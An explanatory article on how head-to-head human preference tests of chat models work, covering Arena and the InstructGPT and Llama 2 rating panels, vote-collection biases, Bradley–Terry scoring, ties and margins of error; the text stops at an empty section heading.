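# Human preference tests between chat models and their reliability

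## What a head-to-head preference test measures

A head-to-head preference test compares two chat models by showing people an answer from each to the same request and asking which they prefer. Researchers and companies add up these choices to rank the models, and often treat the ranking as evidence about the models' training. The best-known test has run since 2023 on a public website, Arena, but AI developers also pay panels of people to make the same kind of comparison privately.

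For example, a person might ask for an email to a landlord who is keeping their deposit over a scuff on the wall, asking for the money back. Two answers, A and B, appear side by side without the names of the models that wrote them. Answer A is a courteous five-line email, while B is three times as long, cites a section of housing law and sets a deadline. The person reads A, skims B, decides that B sounds more likely to get the money back, and votes for it. The software records the names of the two models and a win for the one that wrote B.

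The stored result doesn't show whether the person found B slightly better or far better, whether the length or the legal citation decided the vote, or whether the cited section of housing law exists. A vote measures only which of two answers one person preferred for one request, so any broader conclusion has to be inferred from many votes.

A *rater* is anyone who votes, whether a paid worker, an expert or a volunteer. A *vote* is one rater's verdict on two answers to the same prompt (the text that the user sends). A *decisive vote* names one answer as better. Raters can often also call a tie or cast a *both-bad vote*, which rejects both answers. A model's *win rate* is the share of votes it wins against an opponent, and it depends heavily on how the tester counts ties and both-bad votes. Suppose raters cast 100 votes on models X and Y, with 45 for X, 30 for Y, 15 ties and 10 both-bad votes.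 X's win rate is 60% if only decisive votes count, 45% if every vote counts, and 57.5% if X gets half a win for each tie and each both-bad vote. A 60% win rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the counting method. *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), the post that introduced Arena, excludes ties from the win rates it reports.

The result also depends on the *prompt distribution*, the mix of requests used in the test. A test full of poetry requests and a test full of tax questions can easily produce different winners from the same two models.

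### The models and the training behind them

A language model that has only been through pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict the next word of a huge body of text, converses poorly. Given a question, it may continue with five more, since lists of questions are common on the web. An *instruction-tuned chat model* is a language model trained further to follow requests and converse. Votes show the difference clearly. In Arena's first table, Meta's LLaMA-13B, which lacks this further training, scored 932. Vicuna-13B, which the research group LMSYS made by training LLaMA further on conversations that users had shared, scored 1169. On Arena's chess-style scale, a gap of that size means Vicuna is expected to beat LLaMA about four times in five.

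An *alignment method* is a training procedure that developers apply after pretraining to make a model's answers more helpful, honest or safe. Four terms cover most of what the later comparisons involve:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example answers, which people often write for the purpose. The examples show what a good answer looks like but contain no information about which of two acceptable answers people would prefer.
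- A reward model learns from human preferences to turn a prompt and an answer into a single number, a prediction of how highly people would rate that answer. Training pushes the number for the answer that a rater chose above the number for the answer that the rater turned down.
- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has the chat model write answers, scores them with the reward model, and shifts the chat model towards answers that score well. Developers usually add a penalty for straying far from the starting model, which limits how much the chat model can profit from the reward model's mistakes.
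- Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the chat model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Each update makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, with the starting model's own probabilities as the baseline.

RLHF and DPO thus train models on the same kind of judgment that a preference test collects. When a model trained with RLHF beats its predecessor in such a test, the win partly confirms that the training achieved its aim of producing answers people vote for. Collecting more votes of the same kind can't establish whether those votes track helpfulness, honesty or safety.

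### Why people, and why in pairs

Much AI evaluation needs no human raters. A script can check whether a sum is correct or a program passes its tests, and it can mark thousands of attempts overnight. But requests to a chat assistant can be open-ended, such as a request for an email to a landlord, and it is very hard to write a program that judges the quality of the reply. Zheng and colleagues gave this as their reason for building Arena.

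The alternatives in early 2023 used fixed questions, automated judging or both. HELM and lm-evaluation-harness, two standard test suites, ran models on academic datasets and scored the answers by program. The evaluation of Alpaca, an early chat model from Stanford, used human judges but a fixed set of questions. LMSYS itself had tested Vicuna by having OpenAI's GPT-4 write the questions and judge the answers. On Arena, users do both. *Chatbot Arena*, a 2024 paper by Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, argues that this kind of live evaluation can reflect real use more accurately, though it grants that human preferences are noisy. The argument seems right, but "real use" here means use by the people who choose to visit Arena.

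A rater could also score each answer separately, say out of ten, but raters differ in strictness. One might give a six to an answer that another would give an eight, so if different raters see different models, a difference in strictness looks like a difference in quality. Scores also bunch near the top once most answers are decent. When comparing two answers side by side, a strict rater and a generous one can still agree on which is better.

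Pairwise choices measure relative quality, not absolute quality. If X beats Y in 60% of decisive votes, both may be excellent or both may be useless, though "both bad" votes give a little information about absolute quality. Win rates among this year's models also can't show that they improved on last year's, unless some of the old models stay in the pool as opponents.

The number of pairs also grows quickly as models are added. Nine models make 36 pairs, and 394 make 77,421. Zheng and colleagues therefore wanted a system that could rank many models without enough votes on every pair, place a new model after relatively few trials, and put all the models in a single order. But raters' preferences may not fit a single order, because a majority can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. A single ranking hides this cycle.

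### Reliability and validity

A test is *reliable* to the extent that repeating it would give the same result, and *valid* to the extent that it measures what its users say it measures. A preference test can be highly reliable without being valid.

In a hypothetical test, raters with no medical training compare two models' answers to questions about drug doses. Model P writes confidently and gets one dose in ten wrong, while Model Q writes hesitantly and gets one in a hundred wrong. The raters choose P in 70% of 1,000 decisive votes. If the testers collected another 1,000 votes from a new panel of the same kind on similar questions, sampling error alone would usually change the result by no more than about four percentage points, so the test is reliable. It may also be a valid test of whether lay readers prefer P's answers. But as a test of which model gives safer medical advice, it favors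 the wrong model, and ten thousand more votes would make that error look more certain without correcting it.

Validity has to be judged separately for each claim, because the same votes can support one claim and be nearly worthless as evidence for another. The margins of error on a leaderboard reflect reliability, not validity, and only the part of reliability that concerns chance variation among similar votes. They don't cover how the results would change with other raters or other prompts.

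Arena has begun to report more than preference. *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی*, an August 2026 survey of Arena's tables by the Iranian news agency Mehr News, describes a factuality measure that Arena added this year for text and search. The measure extracts checkable claims from answers and verifies them. Arena would have had little reason to build it if votes already measured factual accuracy.

### What people use the votes for

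When developers release a model, they use preference tests to claim that raters preferred it to its predecessor or a rival, or that it entered a public ranking near the top. Votes also inform decisions before release. By April 2025, Arena counted more than 300 pre-release tests in addition to 400 public models. That June, the platform, then called LMArena, told its users that their preferences had already changed how labs train models and which models they release. The platform has an obvious interest in saying so, but the volume of pre-release testing makes it believable. A preference test is fairly natural evidence for a claim like "people who try this model will tend to like its answers".

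Public leaderboards use the votes to rank models. Arena's gives each model a *Bradley–Terry score*, a number chosen so that differences between scores predict win rates. *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), from the Chinese news site IT之家, reports that in the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the text ranking with 1527 points (±10), followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 1520 (±5). A seven-point lead corresponds to about 51 wins in 100 decisive votes, a much smaller difference than a reader who sees only "first" and "second" will imagine. Positions seven to ten were within two points of one another.

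*Introducing SEAL Showdown* (Gu, 2025) presents one of Arena's competitors, a leaderboard from the data company Scale. Gu argues that popular rankings rely heavily on hobbyists and don't show much about what other people prefer. Scale collects votes from contributors whose country, age, language and education it can verify, and reports results by group. Scale was promoting its own product, but the criticism is about validity and still holds.

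Researchers put the votes to their most demanding use, which is to judge whether one training method is better than another. For a clean test of DPO, for example, they would give two copies of one base model the same SFT, add DPO to only one, and have the same raters compare the two models on the same prompts. Any difference in votes beyond chance then comes from DPO.

Leaderboards rarely compare models that differ in only one respect. Arena's first table comes close with Vicuna-13B and Alpaca-13B. Both started from LLaMA, but Vicuna was trained on shared conversations and Alpaca on demonstrations of instruction-following. Vicuna led by 161 points, enough to predict a win about 72% of the time. This lead doesn't establish that conversations make better training data, because different teams built the two models and their data also differed in amount and length. Similarly, LMSYS's *Chatbot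 Arena* (2023), an update from December of that year, listed Tulu-2-DPO-70B as one of the two best open models, but the model's rank alone can't show how much of its success was due to DPO, the training method in its name.

### From training signal to public scoreboard

Developers trained models on people's choices between two outputs before such choices were used to rank models. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short clips of an agent at work, in Atari games and other tasks, and asked which clip looked better. The agents learned to play from those choices, without access to the game's score. The method suits tasks that are hard to specify but easy to judge, which include many writing tasks. OpenAI applied it to summaries and then, in 2022, to InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that followed instructions. Contractors wrote example answers for supervised fine-tuning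 (SFT) and ranked alternative answers to train a reward model, which OpenAI then used to train InstructGPT through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI also tested the result by asking people whether they preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's.

ChatGPT followed in November 2022, and by the spring of 2023 universities, companies and volunteers were releasing several open chat models a month, including Alpaca, Koala, Vicuna, OpenAssistant and Dolly. Their makers had no common way to compare them. LMSYS, whose core members were researchers at UC Berkeley, opened Chatbot Arena on 24 April 2023 and had 4,700 valid votes on nine models about a week later. Each pair of models received about 130 votes on average, but the votes were unevenly spread because LMSYS first favoured match-ups it expected to be strong and only later drew pairs uniformly at random. Most prompts were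 in English. LMSYS's own Vicuna came first, which might suggest bias, although the ranking used only votes that people cast while the models' names were hidden.

By December 2023 LMSYS had collected over 130,000 votes on more than 40 models. In September 2024 Chatbot Arena moved to its own address, lmarena.ai. LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) gives the need for more independence as the reason. In April 2025, when the platform had over three million votes, its researchers formed a company called LMArena. The site then had about a million visitors a month, according to McKay's *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company*.

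The platform grew much faster after that. LMArena's *Fueling the World’s Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform*, a funding announcement of January 2026, claimed 50 million votes since the previous May. Later that month the company shortened its name to Arena and reported more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries. In *$100M in eight months*, its chief executive, Angelopoulos, put the totals by the end of June at over 700 million conversations and 82 million votes, with more than 10 million visitors a month. These are the company's own counts, mostly from posts about its finances, and it now also sells evaluations to AI developers.

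Arena's 82 million votes from 700 million conversations amount to about one vote for every eight or nine conversations. Some of the other conversations were with a single model of the visitor's choice, so there was nothing to vote on, but many people evidently read two answers and leave without voting. The total also covers far more than written answers, since the 50 million votes in the January announcement included images, video, search and web development as well as text. Mehr News reports just over 7.9 million votes across 394 models for the text ranking of 21 August 2026, less than a tenth of the total Arena had announced two months before.

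## How a vote is collected, from prompt to verdict

Before anyone votes, the people running a preference test find prompts, generate answers, decide which answers to show together, write the question raters will answer and provide the voting buttons. Any of these steps can favor one model, even when every rater votes honestly.

Preference tests have two main designs, the paid panel and the open platform. In a paid panel, a developer hires raters and gives them prompts that other people wrote. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes in detail the panel OpenAI used to compare InstructGPT with GPT-3. *Llama 2* (Meta, 2023) describes another, which compared Llama 2-Chat with ChatGPT and several other models. On an open platform such as Arena, visitors bring their own prompts and vote on the answers.

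### Finding the prompts

OpenAI took most of its prompts from customers who had tried early versions of InstructGPT in its Playground, a web page for experimenting with models. It removed near-duplicates, kept at most 200 prompts per customer, and made sure that no customer's prompts appeared in both the training and the test data. Without that last step, InstructGPT could have won partly because it had been trained on requests from the same customers.

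The source of the prompts could still favor InstructGPT, because its users wrote instructions, while GPT-3's users mostly wrote prompts in other forms that suited GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, and the results changed little, so the style of the prompts is unlikely to explain the win. But both sets of prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and for most of the project OpenAI chose those customers from a waitlist that had started with its own employees.

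Meta assembled its own prompts. The test against ChatGPT used 1,917 single requests and 2,256 longer conversations, covering factual questions, writing, language help, recommendations and dialogue. According to the report, there were no coding or reasoning prompts, although its examples include an arithmetic problem about jelly beans. A developer that assembles its own test can unintentionally favor its model by covering the tasks it has worked on and leaving out others. Because the test included no coding, the result is of little use to a programmer choosing between the two models.

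Visitors, not developers, choose the questions on Arena. LMArena told its users that around 70% of each month's prompts are new, which makes it hard to prepare a model for the exact wording of those prompts. But different pairs of models face different questions on Arena, whereas a panel can put the same 4,000 prompts to every pair. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a page describing 128,287 released Arena comparisons, notes that prompts almost never recur across pairs. With few votes, a model can therefore look strong because its visitors happened to ask for things it does well.

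The site also influences what visitors ask. Arena's front page suggests starter coding tasks, such as building a landing page, a dashboard, a browser game or an online shop. Visitors who arrive without a question in mind will probably click one. Arena ranks coding separately, so the effect on the text ranking may be small.

Arena excludes some prompts from its ranking. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in September 2025 it began filtering requests for images out of its text votes. Text models can't produce images, so votes on these requests could only have rewarded the model that best explained why it couldn't.

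### Generating the answers

Operators usually begin the conversation with a *system prompt*, instructions for how the model should behave. Meta gave ChatGPT the same system prompt as Llama 2-Chat, reasoning that ChatGPT had none of its own. The instructions in that prompt are to give helpful, respectful and honest answers and to explain when a question makes no sense.

Meta's researchers ran the human test with the same system prompt for both models, and also with no system prompt for ChatGPT. Without ChatGPT's prompt, Llama 2-Chat's win rate rose from 36% to 44% overall, and from 36% to nearly 49% on single requests. Meta's prompt had apparently been helping ChatGPT, so a few sentences changed the result even though both models stayed the same. Neither condition is clearly the right one, because a company that builds a product on ChatGPT can write whatever system prompt it likes.

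GPT-3 does much better when a few worked examples come before the request. Two InstructGPT researchers each spent an hour looking for the best such text, and the winner was selected using OpenAI's reward model. Raters preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, but to GPT-3 with the added text only 71% of the time. If the researchers had published only the 85% figure, readers would have credited InstructGPT's training with the whole gain, though an hour of writing could have supplied part of it.

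Chance also affects the answers. A chat model picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random from weighted options, and a setting called *temperature* controls how often it picks unlikely ones. Giving both models the same temperature may still favor one of them. When Meta's researchers used a reward model to choose the best of many answers, they found that RLHF changed which temperature worked best, so they had to adjust it during training. Raters see single answers, not the best of a batch as in that finding, but it is still a good reason to publish the temperature. A developer would gain a much larger advantage than temperature gives by generating ten answers from its own model and showing raters the best one.

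Length limits can also affect votes. OpenAI removed prompts longer than 1,000 tokens and capped answers at the same length. Meta allowed 1,000 tokens against open models and 2,000 against closed ones, although Llama 2-Chat could handle 4,000, and *Llama 2* says the lower limit may have hurt it. A model that writes at length may have its answers cut off under a tight limit but can look more thorough under a loose one.

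Many current models have a setting for how much computation they use to reason before answering. Arena lists each setting as a separate entry, so claude-opus-5-high and claude-opus-5-max joined its text ranking on the same day in July 2026. A claim that "Claude Opus 5" won a comparison is incomplete without the setting.

Arena's policy of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, allows a model's provider to choose its system prompt on the platform. *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, an undated version of the policy that also covers a newer agent mode, doesn't contain that sentence. Providers who can choose the system prompt could write one to suit Arena's voters, and their customers might then get rather different answers from the ones that earned the score.

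### Choosing the pair and hiding the names

In a panel, the developer chooses which models to compare. Meta put Llama 2-Chat in every pair. OpenAI compared each of its models with the same baseline, a version of GPT-3 trained only with SFT, because that version's quality was near the middle of the group. A very weak baseline would have lost to every model, which would have hidden the differences between the stronger ones.

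Arena itself selects the two models for each comparison, which it calls a battle. Under the April 2026 policy, every battle includes at least one publicly available model, and at least 20% of battles involve only public models. Each public model usually has the same chance of selection, but Arena may raise the chance for new or leading ones. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) notes that the selection weights have changed over time as models joined and left. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) describes an adaptive method, from Arena's 2024 paper, that favors the pairs whose results should most reduce uncertainty about the scores.

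Arena fits scores that account for the strength of each model's opponents, and it gives more weight to votes on pairs of models that it rarely draws. Because pairing is uneven, ranking by raw win rate would favor a model that mostly met weak opponents.

Raters also shouldn't know which model wrote which answer, because they might favor a famous name. Meta labeled the answers Model A and Model B. Arena reveals the names immediately after the vote and, according to its *FAQ*, ignores any vote cast once the names are visible. It also ignores votes from its side-by-side mode, in which visitors choose the two models themselves. An answer can still reveal which model wrote it, for example by naming the company that built the model. Arena has a filter for such leaks, which it has applied more consistently since January 2026.

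The position of the answers on the screen can also affect the vote. Suppose that careful readers would choose model X over model Y 60% of the time, but one rater in ten picks the left-hand answer without reading either. X then wins 64% of the votes if it always appears on the left and 54% if it always appears on the right. Random placement gives 59%, which removes most of the distortion but leaves the result slightly closer to an even split. Meta randomized the sides for this reason.

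Arena found a bias of this kind in 2026. In February it announced an experiment that would occasionally place battles inside visitors' direct chats with a single model. In March it began turning 10% of direct-chat sessions into battles between two randomly drawn models, and on 12 May it began counting the votes.

In those votes, the left-hand answer had an advantage. So did any model from the same organization as the model that had written the earlier part of the chat, even though the names were hidden. The visitors may have grown used to that organization's style, or the new answer may have fitted better with what came before. Arena added a correction for each bias to its score calculation.

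### One turn or several

A test that stops after one answer favors a model that answers immediately over one that first asks a useful question. Longer conversations avoid this, but someone has to produce the earlier turns. Meta's annotators used four methods: talking to ChatGPT, talking to Llama 2-Chat, alternating between the two, and keeping the better of the two models' answers at each turn. If they had talked only to Llama 2-Chat, every test conversation would have followed directions that suited that model.

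The raters then judged only the final answer, which *Llama 2* lists as a limitation. Both models continued from the same prepared conversation, so the ratings could not reflect mistakes that either model would have made in earlier turns. The paper suggests it would be more interesting to have the models complete a task and ask people to rate the whole experience. *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), which also compared Llama 2 chat models with ChatGPT, came closer to this by having raters choose between whole conversations.

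On Arena, visitors decide how long to continue a conversation before voting. According to Arena's September 2026 help page, *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, the same two models answer follow-up prompts until the visitor votes, and then the platform draws a new pair. This is closer to ordinary use than a prepared conversation is. But a visitor who votes after the first answer may miss problems such as code that doesn't run.

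Battles inside direct chats include the earlier conversation. Arena reports that prompts in these battles tend to be longer and harder, with more coding and more detailed instructions. Starting to count these votes therefore changed the mix of prompts behind Arena's rankings as well as the number of votes.

### The question and the buttons

Arena asks visitors which response they prefer. Arena's *How It Works* adds only that they should decide which answer "best fits your needs". Meta asked its raters which response was better and reminded them in brackets that better meant "helpful while also being safe and honest". OpenAI gave its raters long written instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room.

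OpenAI told the raters to put helpfulness first when they produced the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in most cases during the final evaluations. In those evaluations, raters could still prefer a much more helpful answer if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the subject wasn't in a high-stakes field such as medicine or law.

Suppose a user asks for a persuasive leaflet claiming that a safe vaccine causes a disease. Model X writes the leaflet, and Model Y explains that the claim is false. A rater following the training instructions would tend to choose X, and one following the test instructions would choose Y. The two raters could have identical tastes and still vote differently, so a win rate is hard to interpret without the instructions.

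Instructions to raters can also change the models that developers train on the votes. InstructGPT sometimes hedged at length over simple questions, such as what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed. Ouyang and colleagues suspected this was partly because they had told raters to reward answers that admitted uncertainty.

An open question like Arena's avoids imposing the researchers' priorities. Arena's visitors also know what they meant by their own prompts, while panel raters have to guess what someone else wanted. OpenAI let its raters skip prompts that were too unclear, but that favours models that do well on clear requests over those that are good at working out vague ones.

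The answer scale determines how much of the rater's opinion is recorded. OpenAI's raters gave each answer an overall score from one to seven, ticked boxes for specific faults such as invented facts or harmful advice, and then ranked all the answers to the prompt, with ties encouraged. When collecting training data, OpenAI showed them four to nine answers at a time. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons, which aren't independent because one person made them all for a single prompt. When the researchers shuffled such comparisons together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted, meaning it learned the training examples too closely and predicted new ones worse.

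Meta's raters chose one of seven labels, from "A is much better" through "About the same" to "B is much better". Meta's report reduces these to wins, ties and losses, but its description of the method doesn't specify whether "slightly better" counts as a win or a tie, which could matter a lot when two models are close.

Against ChatGPT, the largest Llama 2-Chat model won 36% of comparisons, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%. Excluding ties, it won about 53%, but a reader who sees only the 36% win rate might think it lost badly.

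Arena's standard battle has four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. The last one appeared on 29 April 2023, five days after the site opened. Without it, a visitor who receives two useless answers has to pick one, call a tie or leave.

Common rating systems treat a tie as evidence that two models are equally good and move their ratings closer together. But *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) found that ties are more common on very easy and highly objective requests. If both models correctly name the capital of France, the tie reflects how easy the question is more than how the models compare.

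Rankings also depend on how researchers record comparisons without a winner. The Stanford AIMS Lab page scores a tie as half a win but a both-bad vote as zero, the same as a loss. In Arena's battles inside direct chats, visitors can only choose a side or skip, and Arena discards the skips, so every vote it keeps picks a winner. Arena's rankings now combine these votes with votes from people who could also call a tie.

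### Checking the raters and their votes

OpenAI did most of its checking before the work began. It hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and Scale AI, after testing candidates in four ways:

- how often they agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive, for example because they were violent or political;
- how often they agreed with the researchers' rankings of answers;
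- how well they wrote answers to sensitive prompts;
- which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge.

The researchers used rough cutoffs of 75% agreement on the first two tests and a score of six out of seven on the third, but made the final selection by judgment.

Screening of this kind removes careless raters, but it also removes careful people who disagree with the researchers, so the panel's votes partly reflect the researchers' taste. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim to have found the right people to supply preferences. They also hired a second group from the same companies without the screening test, and this group preferred InstructGPT by a similar margin. The screening therefore probably doesn't explain InstructGPT's win, although both groups worked from OpenAI's instructions.

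Panels differ in how many people judge each pair. To limit costs, OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons, which makes it impossible to tell a close call from a careless vote. Meta used three raters per pair and reports that using five in earlier trials made no significant difference to the results.

Arena has no entrance test, and visitors can vote as often as they like, so it checks the votes afterwards. Since September 2025 it has removed votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns, to exclude people who vote arbitrarily. The changelog entry doesn't give the rule, so it is unclear whether the filter also removes people who read carefully but have unusual taste. If so, it would favor models with majority appeal.

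Voters are also hard to identify. In the public voting records that Chen and colleagues studied, which run to August 2024, each voter's identifier comes from the network address. Two people in one office can therefore appear as one voter, and one person with a phone and a laptop can appear as two.

### What later reports disclose

To repeat a preference test, an outsider would need the prompts or a good description of them, the exact model versions, the system prompts and generation settings, the question raters were asked, the number of raters, and how ties were treated. *Llama 2* provides much of this, including the full system prompts and the wording of the question. It also warns that different prompts or instructions could have produced different results.

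Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a prompt set with roughly 10% easy, 30% medium and 60% hard prompts. Meta kept these prompts from the teams building the models, which removed the most direct way of tuning a model to the test. Raters said which of two responses they preferred, and the report gives win rates for separate capabilities. The largest Llama 3 model beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet on English prompts but only matched it on multilingual ones, a difference that a single total would not show.

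The report identifies the opposing models less clearly. It gives GPT-4 a dated version but lists GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only as the "API version", the one developers reach through the company's online service. A provider can change the model behind such a name. Earlier research that Chen and colleagues cite found that the model behind ChatGPT behaved differently on several tasks in June 2023 than it had in March.

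*Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* is more precise on this point. It names the version of ChatGPT, gpt-3.5-0301, and reports that at least three paid raters judged each pair on a seven-point scale. But it evaluates the Llama 2 models of 2023. Neither document is good evidence of how much laboratories disclose about their panels for models released in 2026.

Arena has published its ranking code and releases part of its data, including prompts, votes and the models in each pair. Outsiders can therefore recalculate scores from a sample, but they can't examine every conversation behind the official ranking.

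The table sets the two panels beside Arena's standard battle.

| Step | InstructGPT panel (2022) | Llama 2 panel, against ChatGPT (2023) | Arena (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Mostly from OpenAI customers absent from the training data | 4,173 prompts that Meta assembled, by its account without coding or reasoning | Visitors' own |
| Answers | 1,000-token cap; GPT-3 tested with and without added examples | 2,000-token cap; same system prompt for both, then a rerun without ChatGPT's | Reasoning settings listed as separate entries; provider could choose the system prompt under the April policy |
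| Pair | Each model against a GPT-3 model with SFT | Llama 2-Chat in every pair | Drawn by the platform with changing weights |
| Names and order | Several outputs ranked together | Model A and Model B, random sides | Names hidden until the vote |
| Turns | One answer per prompt | Single requests and prepared conversations; only the last answer judged | As many as the visitor wants before voting |
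| Question | Long instructions, with truth and harmlessness usually first | Which is better, meaning helpful, safe and honest | Which response the visitor prefers |
| Scale | Scores from 1 to 7, fault boxes, then a ranking with ties | Seven labels, reported as win, tie or loss | A, B, tie or both bad |
| Checks | Screening test; usually one rater per comparison | Three raters per pair | No screening; filters for odd voting patterns and leaked names |

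## How votes become a ranking, and how many are needed

The InstructGPT and Llama 2 panels produced win rates for a few pairs of models. Arena has to rank hundreds of models, although many pairs have rarely been compared directly. Its public log for April 2023 to August 2024 covers 129 models, and only 2,650 of the 8,256 possible pairs had 50 or more decisive votes. Arena fills the gaps with Bradley–Terry scores, which predict a result even for two models that have never been compared. In *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trace the Bradley–Terry model to a 1929 paper by Zermelo and its formalization to Bradley and Terry in 1952.

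### From votes to scores

On Arena's scale, the probability that model A beats model B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((sB − sA)/400))

where sA and sB are the two scores. Equal scores give 50%. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, or 91%. A lead of 2 points means 50.3%, 50 points 57% and 100 points 64%. Only differences count. Adding 500 to every score would change no prediction, so a score of 1500 means nothing until there is another score to compare it with.

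The formula also multiplies odds along a chain of comparisons. If A beats B 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1. If B beats C equally often, the formula predicts that A beats C at odds of 2.25 to 1, or 69% of the time, even if nobody has compared A with C. For 394 models, 393 score differences can therefore replace 77,421 pairwise win rates. This fails when preferences form a cycle, with A usually beating B, B usually beating C, and C usually beating A, because no set of scores can reproduce that pattern.

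Arena finds the scores by *maximum likelihood*, meaning that its software searches for the scores that would have made the recorded votes most probable. This is easy with two models. If X beats Y in 60 of 100 votes, the best gap is 70 points, because that gap predicts that X will win 60% of the time.

With three models, the scores usually can't match every pair's results exactly. Suppose X beats Y in 60 of 100 votes, Y beats Z in 60 of 100, and X beats Z in 60 of 100, where the chain rule would predict 69. The best fit puts X 47 points above Y and Y 47 points above Z. Those gaps predict 57% for each neighboring pair and 63% for X against Z, so all three predictions miss the observed 60%. But the fit correctly predicts X's total of 120 wins in 200 votes. A maximum likelihood fit always makes each model's predicted total wins equal its actual total, even when the predictions for particular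 pairs are off.

The votes must also link all the models. If the models in one group had been compared only with each other, no vote would show how they compare with the rest, and a single ranking would be impossible, as Fang and colleagues note. A model that Arena retired in 2023 can be ranked on the same scale as one from 2026 only if a chain of opponents connects them.

### Why Arena gave up Elo

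Arena's first rankings used Elo, the rating system of competitive chess. Elo works through the votes one at a time and after each one applies the rule

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the steps. The blogger realcwl gives Arena's K as 4. When two equally rated models meet, the winner gains 2 points and the loser drops 2. A model with a 90% chance of winning gains only 0.4 from a win and loses 3.6 from a defeat.

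Elo ratings depend on the order of the votes. If X wins the first 50 of 100 votes against Y and loses the last 50, Elo rates Y higher, while Bradley–Terry rates them equally. When realcwl processed Arena votes in reverse, the ranking was quite different. Favoring recent games makes sense for chess players, who improve and decline, but a fixed version of a chat model doesn't change. People around the world also need to be able to update chess ratings without having every past result, whereas Arena has all its past votes in one place.

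Arena tried to fix Elo by averaging the ratings over 1,000 random orderings of the votes. This steadied the scores, but the margins of error calculated from those orderings were too wide. In December 2023, Arena switched to Bradley–Terry. The average scores and the ranking hardly changed. The main gains were more stable scores and more accurate margins of error, which were now properly wider for new models with few votes.

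The new method, Bradley–Terry, assumes that a model's strength never changes, so Arena had to stop treating successive versions of GPT-4 as one model. Rated separately, the March 2023 version scored 1201 and the June version 1152, a gap that predicts a 57% win rate for the older one. Arena had replaced the March version in late June, so the two had faced different opponents and perhaps been judged by different kinds of visitors. As a check, Arena brought the March version back and collected 1,000 new votes, and its performance held up. Bradley–Terry scores need such checks because the method gives old and recent votes equal weight.

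### Ties and uneven pairing

The basic formula doesn't cover ties, so Arena counts each one as half a win and half a loss. In the earlier example of 100 votes, 45 went to X, 30 went to Y and 25 had no winner. X leads by 70 points if only the decisive votes are counted, and by 53 if the other 25 are included as half wins.

A gap between Arena scores therefore predicts wins plus half the ties, not the share of decisive votes. If 35% of votes on a pair are ties, a model with a 50-point lead scores 57% on Arena's count but wins 61% of the decisive votes. Other versions of the model, such as Davidson's (1970), give ties their own probability, which keeps them separate from wins.

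Uneven pairing can also shift the scores, because the Bradley–Terry model only approximates how people vote, and pairs with more votes have more influence on the fit. If the model were exact, the choice of pairs would affect the precision of the scores but not their expected values. In the example with X, Y and Z, suppose Arena collects 1,000 votes on X against Y instead of 100, and X again wins 60%. X's lead over Y grows from 47 points to 67, and Y's lead over Z shrinks from 47 to 38, although no observed win rate has changed.

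The 2024 paper *Chatbot Arena* corrects for this by dividing each vote's weight by the probability that Arena would draw that pair of models. The scores then estimate what would happen if every pair met equally often. However, a few votes on a rarely drawn pair can have a large effect on the scores. Arena found that its improved weighting scheme made the margins of error wider and left more models tied. Arena can also add terms for length and formatting to the same calculation.

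### Reading the margins

One way to calculate a margin of error is the *bootstrap*. The software draws a new set of votes at random from the real ones, putting each vote back so that some appear more than once and others not at all. It then fits the scores again, and repeats the process many times. The middle 95% of a model's scores is its 95% interval. *Chatbot Arena* compared the bootstrap with "sandwich" intervals, which come from a formula and remain valid in large samples even if the Bradley–Terry model is not exactly right. It chose the sandwich intervals because they were narrower in large samples. The ranking code that Arena later released also calculates its intervals by formula.

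In the text ranking for 31 August to 6 September 2026, which IT之家 reproduced, Claude Fable 5 came first with 1507±5 from 27,189 votes. Claude Opus 4.6, at its high reasoning setting, came second with 1505±4 from 72,099. The two-point gap is smaller than either margin and implies that Fable 5 would win 50.3% of the time against Opus 4.6.

Even that lead is doubtful. If the errors in the two scores are roughly independent, the margin of error on their difference is the square root of 5² + 4², or about 6.4 points. Fable 5's true lead could plausibly be anything from −4 to 8 points, a win rate between 49.4% and 51.2%. The votes show that Arena's voters like the two models almost equally, but not which one is ahead. Knowing that they are nearly equal is probably more useful to someone choosing between them.

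Arena now lists each model's *rank spread*, the best and worst ranks that the intervals allow. In the September table, five other models had intervals reaching above 1502, the bottom of Fable 5's interval, so Fable 5 could have been anywhere from first to sixth. Claude Fable 5.1 entered the table in third place with 1504±11 from 2,906 votes, but it could have been anywhere from first to below tenth.

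However, two models with overlapping intervals aren't always tied. The intervals 1507±5 and 1499±4 overlap slightly, but the 8-point difference between the scores is larger than its 6.4-point margin of error. Rank spreads therefore slightly overstate the uncertainty about any single pair.

### How many votes a comparison needs

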